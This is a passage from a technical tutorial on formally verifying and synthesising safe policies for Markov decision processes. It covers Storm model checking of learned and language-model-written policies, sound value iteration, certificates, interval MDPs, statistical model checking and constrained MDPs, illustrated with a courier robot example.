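Gross found a similar result after changing the platelet policy's orders. The original policy had a 2.9 per cent probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days, compared with less than one in a billion for the best policy. It orders 14 units in 11.8 per cent of the chain's states, but cutting all of these orders to 6 units only reduced the probability to 2.87 per cent. Gross suggests that the policy orders 14 units only when there is already enough stock. However, the share of states is a poor guide to how much an action matters, because the blood bank may rarely be in those states.

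A more specific query was more useful to the people running the blood bank. Gross asked for the probability that stock stays at five units or more until it suddenly runs out, which was 1.5 per cent. About half of all shortages would therefore come without a period of low stock to warn the staff.

Rechecking can also reveal a weakness in a policy that has the best possible result. The sepsis policy reaches a survival probability of 0.8751, the maximum for its model. This is unsurprising, since Gross first trained it to imitate an optimal policy from Storm and then replaced any suboptimal action during further training. Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability. It dropped most when the removed input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A separate test ranked this input as the most important in 93.4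 per cent of states.

The policy may therefore be continuing or adjusting the last dose with little use of information about the patient's condition. In the model this works perfectly, because past doses and the patient's condition are closely related. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* warns that the policy could fail where that relationship differs. Computing the survival probability in the same model cannot detect this problem.

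### Language models that write policies

The procedure only needs an action for each state, so the policy does not have to come from reinforcement learning. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses language models directly as policies. Its tool describes each state in words, prompts the model with the description and converts the reply into an action. A fixed random seed ensures that the same state always gets the same reply. On simple grid tasks, the openly available models tested generally did worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning.

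A newer approach uses the language model only to create the policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write all the weights of a small policy network as numbers, with no training. Storm then checked the network.

A language model can generate a rule in words and then the weights that implement it, because simple rules translate exactly into weights. A common type of artificial neuron outputs r(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If f is a taxi's fuel in whole units, r(f − 3) − r(f − 4) is 1 when the taxi has at least four units and 0 when it has fewer, so two neurons can test for this condition. If g and h are the results of two such tests, a further neuron that computes r(g + h − 1) outputs 1 only when both conditions hold.

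Gross's method has three steps. First, the language model receives the PRISM model, the requirement, a short description of the task and the shape of the network. It writes the network's weights and lists some states with the action it intends for each. A program runs the network on these states and prompts the language model for a correction if the network's actions differ from the intended ones.

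In the second step, Storm uses the full MDP to compute a dataset of the best actions in every state where the requirement is still undecided. The language model receives the states where its network chooses a worse action and edits the network's weights, in up to five rounds. The program keeps the network whose choices match the dataset most often.

In the third step, COOL-MC builds the induced chain and Storm computes the probability that the requirement holds. If this probability is too low, the language model receives it along with a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run. From these, the model must infer which decisions caused the failure and edit the weights again. After at most five checks, the program returns the best network that Storm has checked.

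Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three tasks: crossing a slippery frozen lake, driving a taxi that has to refuel, and trading in a simple stock market. Each model attempted each task three times. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability after the first step, before any repair. This probability was 0.822 on the lake and 1 on the other two tasks.

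Some of these networks nevertheless chose a wrong action in most states. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks agreed with the dataset in only 39 per cent of states but still completed both jobs with probability one. Their mistakes were in states that do not affect the result, many of which the taxi never reaches.

The opposite happened when Gross added a safety requirement. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

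`P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]`

All six runs on this task ended with a network that met the requirement. In one run, the first network met it with probability one, although it chose a best action in only 37.9 per cent of states. The dataset repair raised that share to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to zero. A single wrong action can have this effect if the taxi is certain to reach the state where it occurs. Storm detected the failure, and after one round of feedback the language model produced a network that again met the requirement with probability one.

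This was the only one of the 24 runs in which feedback from the model checker repaired a network, so there is little evidence yet of how well that step works. The case for checking the finished network is stronger, because judging the networks only by their agreement with the dataset would have meant replacing a safe network with an unsafe one.

Even a network that passes may fail if the task changes slightly. Gross took the six taxi networks written for two jobs and checked them on a version with three. Four completed all three jobs with probability one, and the other two with probability zero. The original check could not have revealed this, because it ended after the second job.

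The method has so far worked only on small problems. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the largest model had 16,496 states. Even at this size, 40 of the language models' 95 answers contained weights in the wrong shape, usually a matrix with a few rows too many or too few. Gross also could not rule out that the language models had seen these tasks during training. The dataset repair is available only when Storm can solve the full MDP, and in that case Storm can also supply an optimal policy directly. For an MDP too large for Storm to solve, the language model would have to rely on the first and third steps.

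## How far the computed probability can be trusted

The courier's crash probability of 0.0125 on the long route is exact, because the model has four states and its transition probabilities are assumptions. With a real controller, four things can make the computed number wrong. The solver may stop too early. The model may treat different continuous states as one. The transition probabilities may be estimates from limited data. If the model is too large to solve, the analyst may have only an estimate from simulated runs.

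### Value iteration that stops too early

Value iteration only approaches the true probability, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. It usually stops once no value changes by more than a chosen threshold in a single round. With this rule, the computed probability can be far from the true one when a system takes a long time to reach an outcome.

Suppose a parked van can block the courier's way. In the state *blocked*, the robot stays where it is with probability 0.999 on each step, crashes with probability 0.0005 and delivers with probability 0.0005. It eventually either crashes or delivers, and the two are equally likely, so the true crash probability is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives 0.0005. This change is smaller than the program's stopping threshold of 0.001, so the program stops and reports 0.0005. That is a hundredth of the robot's limit of 0.05, so the robot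 wrongly appears to meet the limit.

A smaller threshold reduces the error but does not determine how large the remaining error is. In *blocked*, the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. With a threshold of one in a million, the program stops after about 6,200 rounds, and its result is still off by 0.001. On the courier's detour, the remaining error is only a quarter of the last change, so the same rule works well there. A relative rule, which divides the change by the new value, also fails in *blocked*. With a threshold of 0.001, the program stops after 694 rounds and reports 0.25.

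*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) demonstrates the problem in PRISM. Its example is a chain of 21 states in which a run starts in the middle and, at almost every step, returns there with probability 0.5. The true probability of ending at one particular end is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM gave 0.000977 under the absolute stopping rule and 0.198 under the relative one. In both cases it reported that the iteration had converged, so the user had no reason to suspect an error.

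Ordinary models rarely produce errors this large. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues ran 294 standard benchmark queries in PRISM with a threshold of one in a million. In 67 of them, the result was off by more than the threshold. The worst errors were in expected totals, and none of the 184 computed probabilities was off by more than 0.001. They also came across a model of an error handler, not designed to make value iteration fail, for which value iteration gave 0.329 when the correct probability was 0.687.

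### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs value iteration twice in parallel. One sequence starts at zero and rises, and the other starts at one and falls. States that cannot reach a crash keep the value zero in both. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. For the courier's detour, the first rounds are:

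| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.0124 | 0.0204 |
| 4 | 0.01248 | 0.01408 |

After three rounds, the upper bound is already below 0.05. An engineer who only needs to know whether the courier meets its limit can stop there.

In *blocked*, the gap after n rounds is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 after 6,905 rounds. On the 21-state chain, Haddad and Monmege's program needed 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. They also proved an upper bound on the number of rounds needed. Suppose that, under every policy, each state has a path of at most I steps to a final state, and let η be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. Then the gap after nI rounds is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. For *blocked*, I is 1 and η is 0.0005, so the bound guarantees a gap of 0.001 after about 13,800 rounds,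 twice as many as necessary. When I is large, the bound is usually far too loose to be useful, so the program stops based on the gap it has computed.

The upper sequence can get stuck if a policy can stay among some states forever. If the courier may also *wait* in *start*, the upper value of *start* begins at one and never falls, because each update takes the highest value of any action, and the value of waiting is the current value of *start*. Haddad and Monmege therefore simplify the model first. To compute a maximum, they merge each such group of states into one and keep only the actions that can leave it, which removes *wait*. To compute a minimum, they give the group the value zero, because a policy can avoid a crash by never leaving. A finished policy needs no merging, only a value of zero wherever no path leads to a crash, as in the previous section.

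*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that, until about a decade ago, popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound stopping rule. PRISM and Storm now offer interval iteration, but they still offer plain value iteration, so the engineer has to check which method produced a result. Some sound methods are faster than interval iteration. The one in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), by Quatmann and Katoen, also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided. After one round in *blocked*, the runs that have ended are split evenly between crashes and deliveries, and any undecided run is back in *blocked*, so the method can immediately return a crash probability of 0.5.

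Rounding is another source of numerical error. Computers store most fractions inexactly, and over thousands of iterations a lower bound can rise above the true value. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), by Hartmanns, addresses this by having the processor round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Programmers can still make mistakes when implementing such a method. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point out that the published description of one sound algorithm had an omission that mattered in only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration with safe rounding and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. On 49 benchmark problems with between one million and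 100 million states, it was about as fast as unverified versions, and its bounds always came within one millionth of each other. The proof does not cover the software that reads the model file and merges states beforehand.

### Certificates that anyone can check

A certificate lets an engineer confirm a result without trusting the solver. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates that work for any finite MDP. For an upper bound on a policy's crash probability, the certificate is a number x(s) between zero and one for each state. It is valid if x(*crash*) = 1 and every other state satisfies

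x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′).

This condition is enough because value iteration starts at zero, which is at most every x(s). If each value is at most x(s) before a round, each new value is at most the average on the right, and so at most x(s). The values therefore never exceed x(s), and neither does the true probability they approach.

Suppose a solver returns an upper bound of 0.02 on the courier's crash probability on the detour, with x(*goal*) = 0. The right-hand side is 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.014, which is below 0.02, so the bound is proved. A bound of 0.01 would fail this check because the right-hand side would be 0.012. The inequality must hold for every available action to bound the maximum over all policies, but for only one action in each state to bound the minimum.

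Lower bounds are harder to certify. An engineer needs one to show, for example, that no policy can meet a limit. If the inequality were only reversed, x(*goal*) = 1 would pass because *goal* leads only to itself, although a robot that has delivered can no longer crash. Chatterjee and colleagues add a second number for each state, such that some path from the state reaches a crash within that many steps. The number is zero for *crash*, and for every other state it must be at least one more than the smallest number among the next states. No finite number can satisfy this rule at *goal*, because it would have to be larger than itself. Only states with a finite number may have a positive lower bound. For a lower bound on the maximum over all policies, the path may use only actions that support the claimed values.

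A rounding error in the last digit can break an inequality and so invalidate a certificate. To prevent this, Chatterjee and colleagues round in the safe direction and move each value only part of the way towards its new value in each iteration. A separate program, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, then checks the certificate using exact fractions.

This method or an exact solver certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million. Kohlen and colleagues' verified solver can therefore handle larger models, but certificates can confirm results from any solver. The team that developed the certificates used them to find several bugs in its own additions to Storm. Neither approach can detect a mistake in the model itself.

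### Continuous states

When a finite model divides position or speed into ranges, engineers often pick a representative point in each range and run the policy only there. The computed probability is then approximate and may be too high or too low. A typical sign of this error is that the probability changes when the engineer uses narrower ranges, as a later section shows for the aircraft system ACAS X.

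Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute an upper bound that holds for every point in a range. Their method requires a known environment and a model of how actions can fail. For example, suppose the courier drives towards a wall and its network receives the distance in metres. It brakes below 1.4 metres and otherwise drives 0.6 metres forward. With probability 0.05 the brakes fail, and the robot drives 0.6 metres forward instead. Any distance below 0.5 metres counts as a crash. The method proceeds as follows:

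1. Take a region of states, such as all distances from 1.0 to 2.0 metres.
2. Split it into pieces on which the network always selects the same action. Here the robot brakes from 1.0 to 1.4 metres and drives from 1.4 to 2.0.
3. For each piece, compute a region that contains every possible next state. Driving leads to distances between 0.8 and 1.4 metres. Braking leaves the robot between 1.0 and 1.4 with probability 0.95, and failed brakes take it to between 0.4 and 0.8 with probability 0.05.
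4. Count a region as a crash if any state in it is one. This applies to the region from 0.4 to 0.8.
5. Repeat for the new regions, up to the required number of steps.

The result is an MDP whose states are regions. Its choices represent uncertainty about which piece of the region the robot is in, not the controller's actions. The maximum probability of a crash within k steps in this MDP is an upper bound on the real controller's crash probability from every point in the starting region.

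The second step is the difficult one for a network. Bacci and Parker pass a whole region through the network as intervals, which gives bounds on its outputs. If the bounds do not determine which action the network selects, the program divides the region and repeats the calculation on the smaller regions.

The bound can be much too high. In the example, the crash probability after one step is at most 0.05 for all distances from 1.0 to 1.4 metres, but only robots that start below 1.1 metres can crash in that step. Splitting the region at 1.1 metres removes this error. Each further step can introduce errors of the same kind, so long time horizons require many small regions.

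For policies that choose actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds the probability of each action within a region to obtain an interval MDP. Suppose the original courier's network takes the short route with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on where the courier starts. The crash probability then lies between 0.039 and 0.056. The upper end exceeds the limit, so the engineer has to divide the starting region to find which positions are safe. Undivided regions often gave intervals too wide to be useful, so Bacci and Parker divide them, choosing where by sampling the network's action probabilities in each region.

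Their 2020 experiments used two small tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart (four state variables) and controlling a pendulum (two). Tools for checking single decisions have since advanced further than tools for checking whole runs. According to Marzari and colleagues, several single-decision tools now handle the convolutional networks that process images. PT-LiRPA, a method from 2025, bounds the probability that a network selects an unsafe action within a region, without assuming a particular kind of sensor noise. Only three entries in the survey's comparison of methods cover several steps. Marzari and colleagues consider formal verification of temporal-logic requirements intractable with many state variables or a long time horizon.

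Much recent work on long runs uses learned certificates. The inequality x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) also applies to continuous states, with a function replacing the table of numbers. If the function is never negative, is at least one in every crash state and does not increase on average from one step to the next, its value at the start is an upper bound on the probability of a crash over any number of steps. Engineers can train a second neural network as the certificate, but they must then prove that it satisfies these conditions throughout the relevant states, not just at the training points. Marzari and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that does this for related safety and stability conditions, but they warn that such methods move the verification problem to the second network instead of removing it.

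### Estimated transition probabilities

In practice, the crash probability of 0.01 on each step of the courier's detour would be estimated from trials. If the true value were 0.02 and the robot stayed on the detour just as often, the overall crash probability would be 0.025 instead of 0.0125. An engineer can detect this sensitivity by changing the estimates slightly and rerunning the check. An interval MDP does this systematically by giving each transition a lower and an upper limit. The actual probabilities can be any values within these limits that add up to one.

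The number of observations needed for an interval follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If an event has probability p and occurs in a share p̂ of n independent observations, the probability that p̂ differs from p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An interval of ±0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 18,400 observations of an action. The courier's model needs four of these intervals, one for the short route and three for the outcomes of a step on the detour. For all four to be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence, each may be wrong with probability at most 0.05 ÷ 4, which raises the requirement to about 25,400 observations. A million intervals would raise it only to about 87,500, but the engineer needs that many observations of every action in every state, and in a large model some states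 occur too rarely for this.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any p, but it gives a wider interval than necessary when p is small. If the robot crashes on 100 of 10,000 observed steps, the inequality gives an interval from zero to 0.024. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives roughly 0.008 to 0.012.

Robust value iteration computes the crash probability for the worst probabilities within the intervals. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes a software package for this. In each round, and for each action, the program:

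1. gives every next state its lowest allowed probability;
2. assigns the remaining probability to the next state with the highest current crash value, up to its upper limit;
3. moves on to the state with the next highest value, until the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 25,400 observations of each action produced exactly the courier's original numbers. With intervals of ±0.01, a step on the detour leads to *goal* with probability 0.78 to 0.80, to *crash* with 0 to 0.02 and back to *detour* with 0.19 to 0.21. The lowest values add up to 0.97. In the worst case, *crash* receives 0.02 of the remaining 0.03 and *detour* 0.01. The crash probability is then 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.025, which is twice the original figure but still meets the limit.

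If the policy is not yet fixed, the program also chooses the best or worst action in each state. The steps above avoid writing out every extreme combination of probabilities as a separate action, which could produce an exponentially large MDP. Haddad and Monmege extended interval iteration to interval MDPs, so the solver can bound its numerical error here too. For a class of interval MDPs, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents algorithms that also cover requirements such as returning to a charger infinitely often.

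The worst case can be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every probability is at the worst end of its range at the same time. This is sometimes realistic, since a wet floor, for example, may make all of a robot's movements less reliable. But if the probabilities are estimated from separate trials, the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction.

### When the environment differs from the model

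Intervals allow for random variation in the data, but not for data collected under the wrong conditions. In the earlier example of the icy short route, the robot crashes only on icy days. If the operator tests that route only in summer, 25,400 trials produce no crashes, and the interval for the crash probability runs from zero to 0.01. More summer trials would narrow this interval, but it would still exclude the true probability over the whole year, which is 0.10.

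Even small differences between the model and the real system can matter over a long run. If, for every state and action, the real probability of each set of next states is within d of the model's, the crash probability within k steps can differ by at most k × d. This is because the model and the real system can be run side by side with shared randomness, coupled so that they separate with probability at most d on each step. With d = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the error could be as large as 0.1, twice the courier's limit.

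No calculation within the model can reveal such a difference, so the engineer has to compare the model with new data, preferably from the conditions in which the controller will work. The model predicts that the courier remains on the detour after one in five steps and completes 98.75 per cent of its deliveries there. If the robot takes noticeably longer or fails more often, something is missing from the model. These common events reveal problems much sooner than crashes do. The operator should continue the comparison after deployment, because floors wear and traffic changes. If the predictions fail, the engineer has to add the missing variable or use wider intervals, then repeat the check.

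### Estimating the probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking is the fallback when a model is too large to check even with the policy fixed, like the 12 by 12 collision-avoidance grid. A program simulates n independent runs of the controller and reports the share that violate the requirement. This method needs only a simulator and doesn't store the state space.

Each run either violates the requirement or does not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. With 95 per cent confidence, an error of at most 0.01 requires about 18,400 runs, and an error of at most 0.001 requires 1.84 million. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent only about doubles the number. For the courier's long route, an error of 0.01 is good enough, because an estimate near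 0.0125 would leave the upper limit well below 0.05.

Rare events require far more runs. If the limit is one crash in a million, an estimate with an error of 0.001 is useless. Reducing the error to one in ten million would take about 184 trillion runs by Hoeffding's formula. An estimate based on the binomial distribution would need roughly 380 million runs for the same accuracy if the true probability is about one in a million. Importance sampling makes crashes more frequent in the simulation and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. This can save a great deal of time, but if the new probabilities are poorly chosen, the simulation can miss an important way of crashing and produce an estimate that looks precise but is much too low.

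The program also needs a rule for when to end a run. If it stops each run in *blocked* after 100 steps and counts the undecided ones as safe, it reports a crash probability of about 0.048. The robot then seems to meet its limit, although the true probability is 0.5. About 90 per cent of the runs are undecided, so reporting that share would expose the error. Requirements with a step limit do not have this problem.

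Open choices cause a different difficulty, because a simulator has to pick an action. If it picks the courier's route at random, the estimate applies to neither the worst route nor the best. With two actions in each of only 20 states, there are more than a million deterministic policies without memory, and simulating a sample of them may miss the worst one. The analyst must also allow for the number of policies compared. If 1,000 policies each have their own 95 per cent interval, about 50 of the intervals could be wrong. To have 95 per cent confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the analyst needs about 53,000 runs per policy.

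Some methods combine simulation with exact bounds. Haddad and Monmege describe one by Brázdil and colleagues, which uses learning to decide which states to update and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each. This can avoid calculating over the whole model while still covering the choices the model leaves open. Statistical model checking on its own works best when the policy is finished, the environment's behaviour is entirely random, the number of steps is limited and the probability is not too small.

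### What a verification report should state

The table lists the minimum information a reader needs to judge a computed probability. The last column gives the entries for the courier on the long route, assuming 25,400 observations of each action, as above.

| Source of error | What to state | Courier on the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | Solver and version, method, rounding, lower and upper bound, and any certificate | Interval iteration with safe rounding; bounds less than 0.000001 apart |
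| Continuous states | How the model divides them, and whether the result is an upper bound or an approximation; for an approximation, results on a finer grid | None in the model |
| Transition probabilities | Number of observations, intervals and joint confidence, where and when the data were collected, and comparison with new data | 25,400 observations per action; intervals of ±0.01 with 95 per cent joint confidence; dry floors only |
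| Sampling | Number of runs, error and confidence, step limit, share of undecided runs, and how the simulator made open choices | Not used |

The engineer should compare the limit with the worst value that these errors allow. For the courier robot, that value is 0.025, so the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the robot meets its limit of 0.05 on dry floors. The trials do not support any claim about wet floors. If the engineer had estimated the worst-case probability by simulation, also with 95 per cent confidence, the sampling error would have to be added to the result, and the combined confidence could be as low as 90 per cent.

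## Synthesising a policy under safety constraints by optimisation

When a check fails, or when no policy exists yet, the engineer can include the crash limit in the search for a policy. A constrained MDP is the problem of optimising one expected total, such as delivery time, while keeping others below set limits. If the model is small enough to write out in full, a linear program solves it exactly. The objective and constraints of a linear program are all weighted sums of the unknowns.

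### The linear program

The policy's action probabilities are a poor choice of unknowns. If a robot makes two risky choices in a row, the probability of a path through both contains the product of the two choice probabilities, so the crash probability is not a linear function of them. The usual solution is to optimise over x(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s during a run. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure.

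Not every set of numbers can be an occupancy measure, because a controller can leave a state only as often as it enters it. For every state that is not final, this gives a flow balance equation:

Σ_a x(s, a) = start(s) + Σ_{s′, a′} x(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s)

The left side is the expected number of departures from s. On the right, start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others, and the sum is the expected number of arrivals at s from any state, including s itself.

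The objective and the safety limit are also weighted sums. If action a in state s takes time c(s, a), the expected total time is Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a). The safety limit is

Σ x(s, a) · P(s, a, *crash*) ≤ 0.05.

Each term is the expected number of times that a particular action leads to a crash. A run can crash only once, so the sum is the crash probability.

Once a solver has found the best x, the policy follows by division:

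π(a | s) = x(s, a) ÷ Σ_b x(s, b)

If the sum is zero, the policy never visits the state, and any action will do. The resulting policy has no memory, but this loses nothing. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites the proof that, in discounted models, where later costs count for less, every policy, including those with memory, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless randomised policy. The same is true of the courier, whose runs end after a finite number of steps on average. Multi-objective model checking, which a later section compares with this approach, uses the same kind of program.

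### The fastest courier within the limit

The courier has three unknowns, one for each action before the run ends. The action *drive* is the robot's only move on the detour. The program is:

- minimise x_short + x_long + x_drive
- subject to x_short + x_long = 1
- x_drive = x_long + 0.20 · x_drive
- 0.10 · x_short + 0.01 · x_drive ≤ 0.05
- all three at least zero.

The second flow equation gives x_drive = 1.25 · x_long. Substituting this leaves x_short as the only unknown. The expected number of steps is 2.25 − 1.25 · x_short, and the crash probability is 0.0125 + 0.0875 · x_short. The expected number of steps falls as x_short rises, so the best policy has the largest x_short that keeps the crash probability within 0.05, which is 0.0375 ÷ 0.0875 = 3/7. The other counts are x_long = 4/7 and x_drive = 5/7, and the run takes 12/7 steps on average, or about 1.71.

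The best policy therefore chooses its route at random, taking *short* with probability 3/7. Neither fixed route does as well, since *short* breaks the limit and *long* takes 2.25 steps. Even in a large model, a policy subject to a single limit has to randomise in at most one state. This is because a solver can always return a corner of the feasible region, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as visited states plus limits, and each visited state needs at least one positive unknown.

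The randomised policy meets the crash probability limit of 0.05 only when the probability is calculated before the draw. Once the draw has selected *short*, that delivery has a crash probability of 0.10. A customer or regulator who wants the limit to hold for every delivery, even after the draw, needs a different constraint.

The optimum also lies exactly on the limit, which leaves no margin for error in the model. This is typical of constrained optimisation, because the optimum uses all the permitted risk whenever more risk allows more speed. If the short route's true crash probability is 0.12, the policy's crash probability is 3/7 × 0.12 + 4/7 × 0.0125, or about 0.059, which is above the limit.

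An engineer can build in a margin by optimising for the worst case. With the earlier intervals of ±0.01, the crash probability could be as high as 0.11 on the short route and 0.025 on the long one. The largest probability of *short* that meets the limit is then 5/17.

| Policy | Probability of *short* | Expected steps | Crash probability | Crash probability if *short* crashes with 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
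| Always *long* | 0 | 2.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Optimum for the worst case | 5/17 | 1.88 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| Optimum for the original model | 3/7 | 1.71 | 0.05 | 0.059 |
| Always *short* | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The margin adds about 0.17 steps per delivery. Here it is enough even for a crash probability of 0.12, which is outside the interval, because the detour is safer than in the assumed worst case.

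*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how the best policy also depends on where runs begin. Suppose half of all deliveries begin on the detour. These are safer than the limit requires, so the best policy can be riskier on the rest, and it takes *short* with probability 6/7. If every delivery later begins in *start*, the same policy crashes with probability 0.0875, which is above the limit. This problem does not arise without a safety limit, because the best action in a state is then the same wherever the run began.

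### Why the best deterministic policy is harder to find

Some engineers do not want a controller that chooses actions at random. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The courier's best deterministic policy is easy to find because only *long* meets the limit. In general, though, a deterministic policy requires each state to have only one positive x(s, a), and this nonlinear constraint makes an otherwise easy problem hard.

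Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to one of 40 depots at random, and the robot then takes either a quick route, which saves some time but adds some risk, or a careful one. The engineer has to choose which depots get quick routes, to save the most time in total while keeping the total risk within the limit. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items that a bag can hold, and 40 depots give about a trillion combinations. A randomised policy avoids this difficulty by using quick routes where they save the most time per unit of risk, and by taking the quick route only some of the time at the depot where the risk allowance runs out.

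Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. McMahan explains why working backwards from the last decision fails. Whether the robot can take a risk in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the risks it takes earlier and in other states it might have reached instead, so its action in any one state can't be chosen before the others.

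McMahan gives an algorithm that gets as close to the best deterministic policy as the user wants, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the required accuracy. It minimises the cost of achieving a given reward, rather than maximising reward under a cost limit. The algorithm adds to each state the amount of reward the policy still has to collect from there, which removes the circular dependence, and rounds these amounts to limit how many different values it must consider. The rounding can reduce the reward slightly but cannot make the policy exceed the cost limit.

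It is harder still to limit the probability that a running total, such as fuel used, exceeds a budget. Even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies such a limit is NP-hard. The courier's crash limit avoids this difficulty because the state records whether a crash has happened, which makes the crash probability an ordinary expected cost.

### When an expected cost is a probability

Constrained MDPs limit expected total costs, while safety requirements usually limit probabilities. The expected total cost equals the probability of reaching the unsafe state if that state is final, the cost is one on entering it and zero otherwise, and the program does not discount later costs. The courier's program meets all three conditions.

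If a run can leave the unsafe state and return, the expected number of unsafe steps is larger than the probability of ever being unsafe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that researchers use this inequality to replace a probability limit with a stricter limit on expected visits. The new limit guarantees the original one but can be stricter than necessary. If a robot that enters a forbidden zone always spends ten steps there, a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of unsafe steps permits only a 0.005 probability of entering. When the model's probabilities are known, this can be avoided by adding one variable that records whether the robot has entered the zone before, so that only the first entry counts.

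Discounting makes a policy look safer than it is. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below one, to keep long totals finite and make learning more stable. If a crash has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, to the total. If all crashes happen at that step, a limit of 0.05 on the expected discounted cost permits a crash probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.366, or about 0.137. A policy can therefore meet the limit while crashing almost three times as often as intended.

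*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a general bound on this error. For a run of n steps, it divides an allowed probability δ evenly among the steps and discounts the allowance along with the cost. The probability of ever leaving the safe states is then at most δ times the average of 1/γᵏ for k from 0 to n − 1. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.086 for 100 steps. For 500 steps it exceeds one and so guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by the same average restores the intended limit, but the smaller allowance also rules out many policies that are safe enough.

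### Limits on every state at every step

Another kind of requirement limits the probability of being in each state at each time. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) gives the example of vehicles that search a disaster area and must not be in certain regions too often. Let x_t(s) be the probability of being in state s at step t, and let d(s) be the limit for that state. The policy must maximise the expected total reward over N steps while keeping x_t(s) ≤ d(s) for every state and step. In a later section, the same limits apply to the share of a fleet in each state.

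Without limits, backward induction solves the problem. It works from the last step to the first, picking in each state the action that gives the highest reward from there on. This works because the best action in one state does not depend on what the controller does in the others. A limit on a state removes this independence, because the actions chosen in all the states that can lead to it count towards the same limit.

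If the engineer knows the initial distribution, a linear program again gives the exact optimum. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in state s and taking action a at step t, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the flow-balance equations linking consecutive steps. Summing the unknowns over actions gives x_t(s), so each limit adds one linear inequality. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's algorithm is useful when the initial distribution is unknown, because its policy meets the limits from every initial distribution that itself meets them.

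A decision rule gives the probability of each action in each state at one step. The algorithm first defines the safe rules as those that turn every distribution within the limits into another one within the limits. A run that starts within the limits and uses only safe rules therefore stays within them. This definition covers infinitely many distributions, but the duality theory of linear programming reduces it to a finite list of linear inequalities. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step:

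1. Among the safe rules, find those with the highest expected remaining reward under the worst distribution that the limits allow. Duality turns this "best of the worst" problem into a single linear program.
2. Several rules often tie. Among them, pick the one closest to the rule that backward induction gives without limits.
3. Calculate the expected remaining reward U_t(s) from each state under the chosen rule, and move back one step.

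Suppose a robot is either at a work site, where it earns one unit of reward per step, or in a yard, where it earns nothing. The probability of being at the site may never exceed 0.5. The run has two steps and one decision between them. A robot at the site stays with probability a, and a robot in the yard moves to the site with probability b. If the probability of being at the site is p now, it is ap + b(1 − p) at the next step. This must be at most 0.5 for every p from 0 to 0.5, which is true exactly when b ≤ 0.5 and a + b ≤ 1.

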